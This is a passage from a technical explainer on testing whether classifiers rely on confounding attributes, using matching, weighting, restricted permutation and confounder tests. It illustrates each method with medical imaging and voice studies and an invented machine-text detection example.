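Matching discards 60% of the invented collection and changes the makeup of the rest. Long texts by people rise from 10% of the original collection to 25% of the matched set. In medicine, matching often changes the base rate even more. If 3% of patients have a disease, pairing each of them with one healthy patient raises the base rate to 50%. This also raises precision. A test that detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy has a precision of 11% among the original patients and 80% in the matched set.

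Weighting is an alternative that keeps all the data. The analyst weights the negatives so that their attributes have the same distribution as those of the positives. In the invented collection, each long human text could have a weight of 4 and each short one a weight of 0.25. Long texts would then make up 80% of the human texts by weight, the same share as among the machine texts, and the length rule would again have an AUROC of 0.50.

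With many attributes, the analyst can train a predictor on the attributes alone to estimate each example's probability *p* of being positive, called a propensity score, and then weight each negative by *p* / (1 − *p*). For a long human text, *p* is 0.8, so the weight is 4.

Weighting also reduces precision, because 200 long texts now carry 80% of the weight of the human class. By a common formula, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, the effective sample size of the 1,000 human texts is only 308. If the human class has no texts of a certain length, weighting can't make a comparison at that length possible.

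### Hip fractures in New York and Adelaide

Hospital records contain many attributes that could act as shortcuts. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a hospital system in New York. About 3% showed a fracture. They trained a model to predict fractures from the X-rays and tested it on 5,970 of them and on four smaller sets. Each smaller set kept all 207 X-rays with a fracture and about as many without one.

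In one of the smaller sets, the radiographs without a fracture were chosen at random. In the other three, they were the nearest matches to the fracture cases. The patient variables were age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The hospital process variables included the scanner and whether the doctor had ordered the image as a priority.

| Test set | Radiographs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
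| Random subsample | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 411 | 0.52 |

Matching only on age and sex would have lowered the score very little. The random subsample shows that neither the smaller size nor the new base rate lowered the score. Leaving out about 96% of the radiographs without a fracture also reduced precision only slightly, because the small number of fractures (207) already limited it. The score's standard deviation under chance rises only from 0.020 to 0.029, or somewhat more in practice because many patients had several radiographs.

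Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the model had predicted fractures mainly through the matched variables. In support of this, they also found that models could identify the scanner from the image with an AUROC of 1.00 and priority orders with an AUROC of 0.79. The hospital process variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

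The model also had little chance to learn what a fracture looks like, because its inputs could easily omit a fine crack in a bone. The researchers shrank each radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarized the network's 2,048 outputs in ten numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to those ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them.

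The score of 0.52 still doesn't prove that the model detected nothing about fractures. Most pairs in the matched set are of patients who differ in scanner, age or urgency, which adds noise to scores that depend on those attributes. Length added noise in the same way when machines wrote half the texts of each length. With ten lengths in such a collection, the detector that uses length and the marker would have an AUROC of only 0.52, against 0.70 among texts of equal length. Comparing each fracture only with its own matched partner would have reduced this noise.

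The same test gave a very different result for a model from Adelaide, Australia. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017) had reported an AUROC of 0.994 for it in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*. Two of them joined the later study, which repeated the matching on their test results. The AUROC was 0.99 both on a random subsample and after matching on all available variables.

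The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict. But a model could hardly reach 0.99 through hospital variables unless those variables predicted fractures almost perfectly. The test set also came entirely from the emergency department, so one important attribute, the department, was already fixed.

The Adelaide model differed in several ways that could explain its success. Gale and colleagues first trained a small network to find the neck of the thigh bone, where the relevant fractures occur, and cropped each image to that region. This removed the edges of the radiograph, where marks from a particular scanner or hospital may appear, and kept a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They also had more fractures to train on, and a radiologist had checked the doubtful labels, whereas the New York labels were extracted automatically from clinical notes. Nobody varied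 these differences one at a time, so the contrast doesn't show which mattered.

### Detecting COVID-19 from voices

Early in the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found 93 papers that reported promising results, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They then ran a much larger test for the UK government, with recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

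Participants recorded themselves reading a sentence, breathing out sharply and coughing. The sentence recordings gave the best results. When the researchers divided people at random into training and test sets, their main model had an AUROC of 0.846.

The way people joined the study can explain much of this score. Many joined through Test and Trace, the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. Others joined through REACT, a survey that invited a random sample of the population and so included many healthy people. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. The researchers assumed that the figures in the general population would be about 65% and 20%. Infection causes symptoms, but recruitment made the association much stronger.

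A predictor that used only whether a participant had any symptoms had an AUROC of 0.85, about the same as the audio model's. The audio model could therefore have reached its score just by recognizing people who sounded ill.

To remove this association, Coppock and colleagues built a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in every stratum. Each stratum was a combination of recruitment channel, sex, ten-year age band and answers to six yes-or-no questions about symptoms and asthma, which allows up to 256 strata for each age band. The matched set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people.

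On this set the AUROC was 0.619. The model tested here was trained on a different set from the model that had scored 0.846. It scored 0.800 on an unmatched test set, so the fairer comparison is between 0.800 and 0.619. The AUROCs within the separate matched strata were all consistent with a value of about 0.62, so no subgroup seems to have a strong signal.

The researchers also trained a model on matched data, so that it could not use the measured symptoms during training either. It scored 0.635 on the matched test set, although it had only a fifth as many training examples. On a matched set of people who joined later, it scored 0.604, while the model trained on unmatched data scored 0.621.

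The model trained on matched data still reached 0.760 on the unmatched test set, so what it learned seems related to the attributes that differ between infected and uninfected participants. Severity is one possibility, because participants matched on whether they report a cough may still cough very differently.

Coppock and colleagues tried two ways of finding out whether unmeasured confounders, such as background noise or unreported symptoms, accounted for the remaining 0.62:

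- They described the matched recordings by the 14 main directions of variation among uninfected people, and trained a classifier on those. They attributed its correct answers to confounding and removed those people from the test set. On the rest, the main model's balanced accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.594 on the full matched set.
- They replaced the audio features of each infected person with those of the most similar uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. An uninfected person's voice cannot contain an effect of the virus, so they took the part of the score that remained above 0.50 as a sign of unmeasured confounding.

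The first method is hard to interpret because removing people one classifier got right tends to lower the score of any similar classifier. The second is more convincing but concerns a weaker model. The researchers call the results inconclusive.

They also tested whether the recordings would add anything to a questionnaire, using a test set that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people. A model using symptoms and basic personal data had an AUROC of 0.757, the audio model 0.733, and a combination of the two 0.787. The gain from audio was statistically significant but small, and the combined model was not always the more useful one when the researchers accounted for the costs of errors. On another group's dataset, the gap between the questionnaire and audio models was wider, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.68 respectively.

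### Other reasons for a drop after matching

Patients in the matched set may be harder to classify than those in the full test set, so a lower score after matching does not prove that the model used the matched attributes, though it is often taken as proof. In the New York study, the average age rose from 61 in the full test set to 74 in the fully matched one. Older hips may have other damage that resembles or obscures a fracture, so even a radiologist who paid no attention to age might make more mistakes. The random subsample does not rule this out, because it changes only the number of patients and the base rate.

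Matching can also remove part of the signal that the model should detect. COVID-19 causes coughing, so matching on coughs removes one of the disease's real effects on the voice. Coppock and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to detect something people could not report themselves. Their comparison with the questionnaire supports that choice, since asking about a cough is easier than recording one. Whether to match on an effect of the label depends on the causal structure and the model's purpose.

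Training on matched data, like training within strata, helps to separate these explanations. A model trained this way that did well on the matched test set would show that the cases are not too hard. The COVID-19 result of 0.635 suggests that little signal remains, at least for models of this kind. Badgeley and colleagues report no model trained on matched data. The Adelaide model shows that a network can detect hip fractures without the help of such variables, but its patients were different and its images were sharper.

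Researchers can also create the confounding themselves, so that they know its cause. In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel combined chest radiographs of children from a hospital in China with radiographs of adults from the United States. They varied how strongly pneumonia was associated with age group in the training data, and always tested on the same balanced set. The ranges in the table cover training sets in which pneumonia was more common among the children and sets in which it was more common among the adults.

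| Share of each class from its main age group | AUROC among children | AUROC among adults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0.989 | 0.770 |
| 85% | 0.989–0.990 | 0.732–0.748 |
| 95% | 0.980–0.983 | 0.684–0.696 |
| 100% | 0.765–0.812 | 0.535–0.555 |

The test set never changed, so harder test cases cannot explain these drops. Each AUROC also compares patients within one age group, so the drops mean the networks had become worse at recognizing pneumonia itself. But among children, even a 95% association barely lowered the AUROC. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest that a more uniform dataset protects against confounding. The children's radiographs were also much easier to classify, which may partly explain the small drop. "Age group" here includes everything else that differed between the two sources, such as scanners and image processing.

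Another way to distinguish a shortcut from hard cases is to reverse the association in the test data. If machines had written 20% of the long texts and 80% of the short ones, the length rule would have an AUROC of 0.20. Hard cases push a score toward 0.50 but shouldn't push it below. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests its models on original, balanced and inverted distributions, and treats the inverted one as the most informative about shortcuts. The best remedy on the balanced distribution of its handwriting dataset included rebalancing the training data and improved AUROC by 4% over the baseline.

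### Medical studies from 2025 and 2026

Many medical studies still make no such check. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* cites a 2025 review in which 79.5% of 44 deep learning studies of Alzheimer's disease did not control for confounders. Confounding can arise even when nobody chooses patients by their diagnosis. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study plan for prostate biopsies, reports that hospitals sampled patients differently and used different scanners. The scanner can therefore become a clue to the cancer's grade.

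Some datasets are less well matched than their descriptions suggest. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) reexamined a Swedish set of recordings of people holding a vowel, which other researchers had used to detect the lung disease COPD. The original publication described patients and healthy controls as matched on age, with averages of 72.0 and 72.1 years. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti counted each person once, the patients were about eight years older on average. The published averages seem to have been calculated over recordings instead of people, and one 80-year-old control supplied 306 of the 1,246 recordings.

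Excluding that person left 30 patients and 37 controls. A model given only age had an AUROC of 0.709, about the same as models that used the voice. The researchers then drew 2,000 matched cohorts, each with about 24 pairs of people no more than two years apart in age, and tested the same models on them.

| Inputs | AUROC, everyone | AUROC, matched on age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.709 | 0.531 |
| Voice | 0.696 | 0.717 |
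| Voice and sex | 0.702 | 0.682 |
| Voice, sex and age | 0.712 | 0.626 |

They checked the matching by computing the AUROC of age alone in the matched cohorts, which was 0.510. This is a better check than comparing average ages, because two groups can have the same average age but different age distributions. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole pairs. Resampling patients and controls separately would have broken up the pairs, and age would again have had an AUROC above 0.60 in 14% of those samples.

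The voice therefore seems to contain some information about COPD besides age, though the voice model's confidence interval is 0.552 to 0.859. Differences in recording conditions could also contribute, and the published data are not detailed enough to rule this out.

Kafentzis and Arvaniti also conclude that a model given age during training learns less from the voice. The matched scores of 0.682 without age and 0.626 with it fit this, and a second tree-based method showed a larger gap. But logistic regression scored slightly higher with age than without. There is also a simpler explanation. Most comparisons are between people from different pairs, so using age adds noise here too, even if the model learned just as much from the voice. Comparing only the two people in each pair would help decide between these explanations.

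Matching during training can still make use of all the data. In *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, Leming and Im (2025) trained a network on hospital brain scans. The patients with dementia averaged 64 years old, and the others 39. The researchers drew new age-matched batches throughout training, so the network could learn from every patient. It saw some patients more often than others, which has much the same effect as weighting them.

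Their AUROCs for the dementia-related disorders ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 on scans from other sites. Because ages in the overall population were still unbalanced, they compared these results with a baseline that received only age, sex, ethnicity and technical details of the scan. The images improved AUROC by 0.154 for vascular dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease and 0.275 for Lewy body dementia. These gains measure what the images add to the confounders rather than how well the model works at a fixed age. They are also rough, because the test data included only nine patients with Pick's disease and 26 with Lewy body dementia.

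In cancer research, the confounder may be another property of the tumor. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict mutations and other biomarkers from images of tumor tissue. The study included 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026).

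Biomarkers often occur together. Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a model can predict one by recognizing the other. According to ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology*, models' accuracy fell substantially when researchers tested them only on high-grade breast cancers or only on tumors with microsatellite instability. For several biomarkers, the models predicted only modestly better than a pathologist could from routine features such as tumor grade.

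A reviewer in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* raised two other possible explanations. The patient populations differed in ways that might affect how predictable a mutation is, and each subgroup might have had too few training examples. The reviewer suggested repeating the analysis in a more uniform group of patients.

The same kind of prediction can hold up better. *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* predicts a label related to microsatellite instability. The image model outperformed a model that used only clinical variables, and adding those variables to the image model brought essentially no gain. The image model's performance fell but remained substantial when each hospital's patients were all in either the training data or the test data, so that the model could not benefit from recognizing a hospital. The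 analysis had no data on sex, staining or scanners, so these could still be confounders.

Comparing patients within strata can also show whether a model works equally well for different groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within strata of hospital, type of view and age. No model had a significant average difference in AUROC between races or sexes. However, the false positive rate differed significantly between the sexes in at least 101 of the models, because a single cut-off does not suit both sexes equally. The comparison may have missed smaller differences in AUROC, since in one hospital's data the typical difference between races had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant.

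## Testing for use of the attribute without splitting the data

The 117 chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well in both sexes, but most had different false positive rates for men and women. The AUROC within each sex shows whether scores track the label when the attribute is fixed. The false positive rate is computed only on patients without the disease, so comparing it between men and women shows whether scores vary with the attribute among patients with the same label.

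In the invented collection, a separate AUROC can answer each question. The first is the usual within-stratum AUROC. The second swaps the roles of label and length, so it is the probability that a long text scores higher than a short text by the same kind of author. The marker is again the stock phrase that appears in 70% of machine texts and 30% of human texts.

| Detector | Machine over human, same length | Long over short, same kind of author |
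|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Marker only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Length and marker | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Within-stratum testing cannot distinguish the last two detectors, although one ignores length and the other ranks every long text above every short one. Readers cannot tell the first detector from the third using the second column, although only the third can recognize machine writing.

The second comparison has to hold the label fixed. Across the whole collection, the marker appears in 62% of the long texts and 38% of the short ones, so the marker detector would rank long texts above short ones with an AUROC of 0.62, even though it does not use length.

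An analyst could make both comparisons by splitting the data. The tests below use all the examples at once, which helps when strata are small or when the attribute has no natural divisions.

### Shuffling labels within strata

A permutation test compares a predictor's performance with its performance after the labels are shuffled. Ordinary shuffling breaks all of the labels' links to the examples, including their link to the attribute, so if the attribute is length, a detector that measures only length would pass easily. Restricted permutation keeps the link between label and attribute by shuffling labels only among examples in the same stratum.

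Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) applied this idea to brain scans in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*. They predicted scores on a dementia test, where the confounding attribute was gender, and people's ages, where it was the hospital. They compared results on the true labels with results on labels shuffled within each gender or hospital, using 500 arrangements in all. All their models did better than chance, so the scans contained information about the labels beyond what the attribute provided.

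Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, set out the procedure in full:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. In each set, shuffle the labels among examples of the same stratum.
3. Train a new predictor on the shuffled training labels.
4. Test it against the shuffled test labels and record the AUROC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
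6. Calculate the *p*-value as the share of these AUROCs that are at least as high as the AUROC with the true labels.

In the invented collection, every shuffle leaves 800 of the 1,000 long texts labeled "machine", so length predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the true ones. The marker no longer helps among texts of the same length, because about 62% of the long texts with either label now contain it. A predictor given both clues can therefore learn only length from the shuffled labels, and its AUROC scores will center on about 0.80. With the true labels it reaches 0.864, and the extra 0.064 comes from the marker.

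That excess looks small because these AUROCs are pooled, and with hundreds of strata it would be tiny even for an excellent detector. The *p*-value is affected less, because the shuffled scores would also vary less. Recording the within-stratum AUROC in step 4 instead would give a more interpretable figure.

No stratum has to be large enough to give a reliable score on its own, but strata with a single class still contribute nothing. The attribute must still be divided into strata. If they are too wide, shuffling also destroys part of the link between attribute and label, so the center of the shuffled scores understates how much the attribute can contribute to the score. Chaibub Neto recommends trying several divisions.

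Training a new predictor for every shuffle can take a lot of compute. A faster version keeps the existing predictor and shuffles only the test labels. It tests that predictor, while the full procedure tests what the training method can learn from the data.

Chaibub Neto illustrated the procedure with simulated patients who had ten features, a disease label and an attribute with two values.

| What the features depend on | Correlation of attribute and label | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, shuffled labels |
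|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute and label | 0.8 | About 0.98 | Centered near 0.9 |
| Attribute only | 0.6 | About 0.75 | Range includes 0.75 |
| Attribute and label | None | Above 0.8 | Centered near 0.5 |

In the first case, the attribute alone could produce an AUROC of about 0.9, but none of 10,000 shuffles matched the true score, so the classifier had also learned to detect the disease. In the second case, the *p*-value was 0.59, so the attribute explained all of the classifier's AUROC of 0.75, a score that would have looked respectable in a paper.

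### What the center of the shuffled scores measures

Chaibub Neto supports the procedure with a theorem about covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Let *X* be a feature, *Y* the label, *C* the attribute and *Y*\* the labels after a restricted shuffle. Then

pCov(*X*, *Y* | *C*) = Cov(*X*, *Y*) − E[Cov(*X*, *Y*\*)],

where E is the average over all restricted shuffles. The left side is the partial covariance, the covariance that remains after one subtracts the part that runs through *C*. In words, the covariance of a feature with the true labels, minus its average covariance with the shuffled labels, is the part that the attribute does not explain.

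Suppose *X* is 1 if a text has the marker, *Y* is 1 if a machine wrote it, and *C* is 1 if it is long. The covariance of marker and label is 0.100, and after restricted shuffling it averages 0.036. The difference, 0.064, equals the covariance of marker and label among both the long texts and the short texts. With more than two strata, the difference is still the average covariance within strata, but it equals the partial covariance only if the relationships are linear.

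Chaibub Neto also used the center of the shuffled scores to answer the second question, reasoning that if it was above 0.5, the predictor must have learned the attribute. The proposed test compares the average shuffled AUROC with 0.5. It limits the number of shuffles to the size of the test set, because with enough shuffles even an average of 0.51 would be significant.

This second test can raise a false alarm, as its inventor soon pointed out. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that the center measures the attribute's contribution correctly only if the features carry no signal of the label apart from the attribute. (It is also correct if attribute and label are unrelated, but then there is no confounding to measure.)

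The marker detector is not given the length of a text, so its AUROC after shuffling should center on 0.50, but it centers on 0.572. The marker indicates who really wrote a text, so it is correlated with length, and length still predicts the shuffled labels. As a result, the marker appears in 57.2% of the texts labeled "machine" after shuffling and in 42.8% of those labeled "human".

For linear relationships, Chaibub Neto and colleagues write the average shuffled covariance as

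*ac* + *bc*²,

where *a* is the attribute's effect on the feature, *b* is the label's effect on the feature, and *c* is the association of attribute and label. Only the first term is confounding. For the marker, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.6, so the second term is 0.144, which is exactly the gap between 57.2% and 42.8%.

The test rarely gave false alarms in the 2018 simulations, but in every simulated dataset without confounding, the attribute was unrelated to both the label and the features. The simulations never included a case like the marker detector's, where *c* is large and *a* is zero.

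The first test does not have this flaw because it requires only that the labels be exchangeable within each stratum, meaning that any order is equally likely if the features carry no further information about them. To answer the second question, Chaibub Neto and colleagues now test directly whether the scores are associated with the attribute among examples with the same label.

### Shuffling the attribute instead

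*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) presents two tests, one for each question. Both use only the predictor's scores, the labels and the attribute, so they need no retraining. They also work when the attribute is continuous.

- The partial confounder test has the null hypothesis that scores are independent of the attribute once the label is fixed. A small *p*-value is evidence of confounding.
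- The full confounder test has the null hypothesis that scores are independent of the label once the attribute is fixed. A small *p*-value is evidence that the predictor detects something besides the attribute.

A small *p*-value is therefore undesirable in the partial test but desirable in the full test. A large *p*-value in the full test does not prove that the attribute explains everything, because the sample may be too small.

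The partial test creates shuffled copies of the attribute that keep its relationship with the label. First, it fits a smooth curve that predicts the attribute from the label, or a logistic model if the attribute is a category. Then it draws random pairs of examples and decides whether to swap their attribute values. For examples *i* and *j*, the odds of a swap are

*q*(*c<sub>j</sub>* | *y<sub>i</sub>*) *q*(*c<sub>i</sub>* | *y<sub>j</sub>*) / [*q*(*c<sub>i</sub>* | *y<sub>i</sub>*) *q*(*c<sub>j</sub>* | *y<sub>j</sub>*)],

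where *q*(*c* | *y*) is the fitted probability (or density) of attribute value *c* for an example with label *y*.

Two machine texts swap lengths with even odds. A long machine text and a short human text swap with odds of only 1 to 16, because the swap would produce a short machine text and a long human text, both of which are uncommon. After many rounds, the shuffled lengths are about as strongly associated with the labels as the real ones are, but are connected with the scores only through the labels. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled copies that are at least as strongly associated with the scores as the real attribute is. The full test works the same way but shuffles the labels, given the attribute.

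The fitted curve is the test's weak point. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that no test of conditional independence can limit false alarms for every possible distribution and still have useful power, so any useful test must make some assumption. Spisak's assumption concerns the label and the attribute, whose relationship researchers usually understand better than a model's scores. In the simulations, false alarms stayed at the intended rate unless the distributions were extremely skewed. Partial rank correlation, a common and simpler choice, gave too many false alarms even when the distributions departed only slightly from a bell shape.

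Spisak objects that Chaibub Neto's approach requires retraining, handles only categorical variables, and fails to control false alarms. The first two objections accurately describe the procedure as published. For the third, Spisak cites work on "balanced permutations", a different scheme that forces each shuffled class to draw equally on both original classes. Shuffling freely within strata has no such restriction, so the objection does not seem to apply to the first of Chaibub Neto's tests. The second test does give false alarms, but for the reason that Chaibub Neto and colleagues had already published in 2019.

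*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the power of the partial test in detail. The ranges below cover 16 combinations of how closely the scores and the attribute are related to the label, with 100 simulations of each.

| Examples | Attribute explains about 4% of score variance | About 12% | About 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
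| 50 | 7–44% | 38–84% | 82–99% |
| 100 | 17–54% | 75–98% | 96–100% |
| 500 | 84–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 or 100 examples, a clean result says little about weak confounding. With 1,000, it is fairly reassuring.

### Predicting intelligence and autism from brain scans

Head motion is a well-known confounder in brain imaging. How much people move in the scanner varies with age, and motion distorts the images. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* warns that a scan-based measure of brain aging could therefore reflect motion rather than aging.

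Spisak tried the tests on two public datasets of functional connectivity, which describes how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. In the first, a model predicted the fluid intelligence of 999 healthy people. Its predictions shared 9.5% of their variance with the true scores and 7.1% with the period in which each person was scanned. The partial test detected significant confounding by scanning period and by age. After Spisak removed either attribute from the features, the test detected no remaining confounding, and the predictions improved slightly.

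The second dataset had 866 people, 402 of them with autism, from many imaging centers. The model's AUROC was 0.71. Its scores shared 12.6% of their variance with the diagnosis, 16.9% with the imaging center, and 11.1% with head motion. The partial test detected confounding by imaging center and by head motion. ComBat, a method for removing differences between batches of data, reduced the share for imaging center to 5%, but the test still found significant confounding (*p* = 0.009).

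The two versions of the paper report different results for regressing head motion out of the features, as Spisak did. In the 2021 version, this made the confounding worse. The variance that the scores shared with motion rose from 11.1% to 35.9%, the direction of the association reversed, and AUROC fell to 0.59. The full test gave a *p*-value of 0.1, so there was no longer good evidence that the model detected anything besides motion. In the 2022 version, the same step removed the confounding, with 0.2% shared variance, a partial-test *p*-value of 0.51 and an AUROC of 0.69.

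The regression results all changed between the versions while the ComBat results stayed the same, which suggests that Spisak changed how the regression was done. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that regressing out motion generally backfires, but it does show that the test can detect a correction that has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

Other researchers have since applied both tests to brain scans. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses them to check for demographic confounders, and *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* uses them to check whether predictions of behavior depend on the volume inside the skull.

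### Changing how strongly a model encodes the attribute

Researchers often decode an attribute from a model's internal activations to try to show that the model uses it. This is weak evidence, because the model's final layer might ignore the features that represent the attribute.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They then froze the networks and trained an extra layer to predict the patient's age from the networks' internal features. The layer's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion networks therefore encoded some information about age.

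To find out whether this mattered, Brown and colleagues varied how much age information the networks encoded and observed how the diagnoses changed. They gave each network two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, on top of shared internal features. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the shared features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less strongly. They trained five networks for each of 25 factors, which gave them 125 networks to compare.

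For each network, they measured how well age could be decoded and how unfair the diagnoses were, meaning how much the true and false positive rates changed with age. Each rate is computed among patients with the same label, so this is a version of the second question. If unfairness rises with how well age can be decoded, they conclude that the network uses age as a shortcut.

They repeated this on altered training sets. In the original set, patients with effusion were about three years older than the others. A biased version widened the gap to 11 years, and a balanced version removed it. They also tested a model that detects an enlarged heart, with race as the attribute, and one that recognizes acne in photographs of skin, with age as the attribute. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding of the attribute went with more unfairness.

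| Condition and attribute | Rank correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The biased and balanced data give the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is not the same as using it. Brown and colleagues selected networks from which age could be decoded equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% per decade in those trained on biased data.

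The method also produced some fairer models. On the biased effusion data, reducing the age information in the model roughly halved the unfairness and only slightly reduced AUROC. For detecting an enlarged heart, some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

The acne result is better described as inconclusive than as ruling out shortcut learning. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its error rates differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was not the cause, because unfairness did not change systematically with the encoding of age. But the correlation between the two was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and these correlations fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance level.

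Among cases with the same label, a model's scores can depend on an attribute that the model never uses, for example because a disease looks different in older patients. The partial confounder test would flag such a model too. Changing the encoding can in principle distinguish this case from actual use of the attribute, but it requires training many networks, so someone who has only bought a detector cannot use this method.

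### Regressing the attribute out of the features

An analyst can try to remove the attribute from the features before training instead of testing whether the predictor uses it. The usual method is to regress each feature on the attribute and train on the residuals. Dahlem and colleagues also used regression, but to remove length from finished scores rather than from features.

Suppose the only feature is the marker, coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its average is 0.62 among the long texts and 0.38 among the short ones, and the regression subtracts each group's average from the values in that group.

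| Text | Before | After | Share written by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with marker | 1 | 0.38 | 90% |
| Long, without marker | 0 | −0.62 | 63% |
| Short, with marker | 1 | 0.62 | 37% |
| Short, without marker | 0 | −0.38 | 10% |

Before the correction, a detector could not distinguish long texts from short ones. Afterwards, each of the four kinds of text has its own feature value, so length can be determined exactly from the feature. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of cut-offs, can learn the four shares in the last column. Its AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.864, the same as if length were an input.

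A linear model, by contrast, can only rank texts by the corrected value, and subtracting the averages has moved long texts down the ranking. Its AUROC falls to 0.574, although it still ranks texts of the same length as well as before. The regression treated a real sign of machine writing as an effect of length, which can happen when correcting finished scores.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found the first problem in real data. They began with an extreme case, where the attribute to be removed was the label itself. A small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 when predicting which of a bank's customers would open a term deposit. After they regressed the label out of the features, the AUROC rose to 0.98, although the typical corrected feature had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. They then shuffled every feature among the customers, which destroys all real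 information about the label. The AUROC was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it.

Across ten benchmark datasets, this extreme correction improved the performance of decision trees in eight, and of random forests and neural networks in seven each. It lowered the performance of linear models, as intended. With weaker simulated attributes, correlated with the label at 0.2 to 0.8, random forests seemed to exploit a leak in five of the ten datasets.

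Hamdan and colleagues also give a medical example. A random forest predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people, with an AUROC of 0.71. Depression often accompanies ADHD, so a researcher might want to remove its influence. Regressing out a depression score raised the AUROC to 0.91, but doing the same with shuffled features still gave 0.84. Most of the apparent success therefore came from the depression score that the regression was meant to remove.

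Leaks are more likely when features take few distinct values, as the marker does, or have skewed distributions. They also grow with the number of features. Hamdan and colleagues recommend the shuffled-feature check whenever performance improves after regression, but the check can miss a leak. In one of their simulations, the leak depended on how the feature and the attribute varied together. Ordinary shuffling hid it, but shuffling the feature among samples with the same attribute value revealed it.

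Regressing the attribute out of the whole dataset before cross-validation can also push accuracy below chance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) report this in the published version of *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, a study of ways to remove confounders from brain scans before classification. They also report that fitting the regression separately in each fold solves the problem.

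The cause resembles the one in Görgen and colleagues' experiment with balanced trial orders. If a correction over the whole dataset leaves features with almost no correlation with the label, a positive correlation in the training part means a negative one in the held-out part. But fitting the regression within folds does not stop the leak. Hamdan and colleagues did so throughout, and nonlinear models still exploited the corrected features.

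Several other comparisons give reasons for caution about regressing out the attribute. When Rao and colleagues trained on samples where hospital and age were associated, regression gave the least accurate age predictions of the four methods tried, and its errors shifted in the opposite direction from the bias, as if it had overcompensated. In a phone-based dataset on Parkinson's disease, with age as the attribute, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that matching produced the pattern of associations that a successful correction should give, while regression failed to stop the classifier from learning age. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, argue against routinely regressing out every available variable, and use restricted permutation to measure the confounding first.

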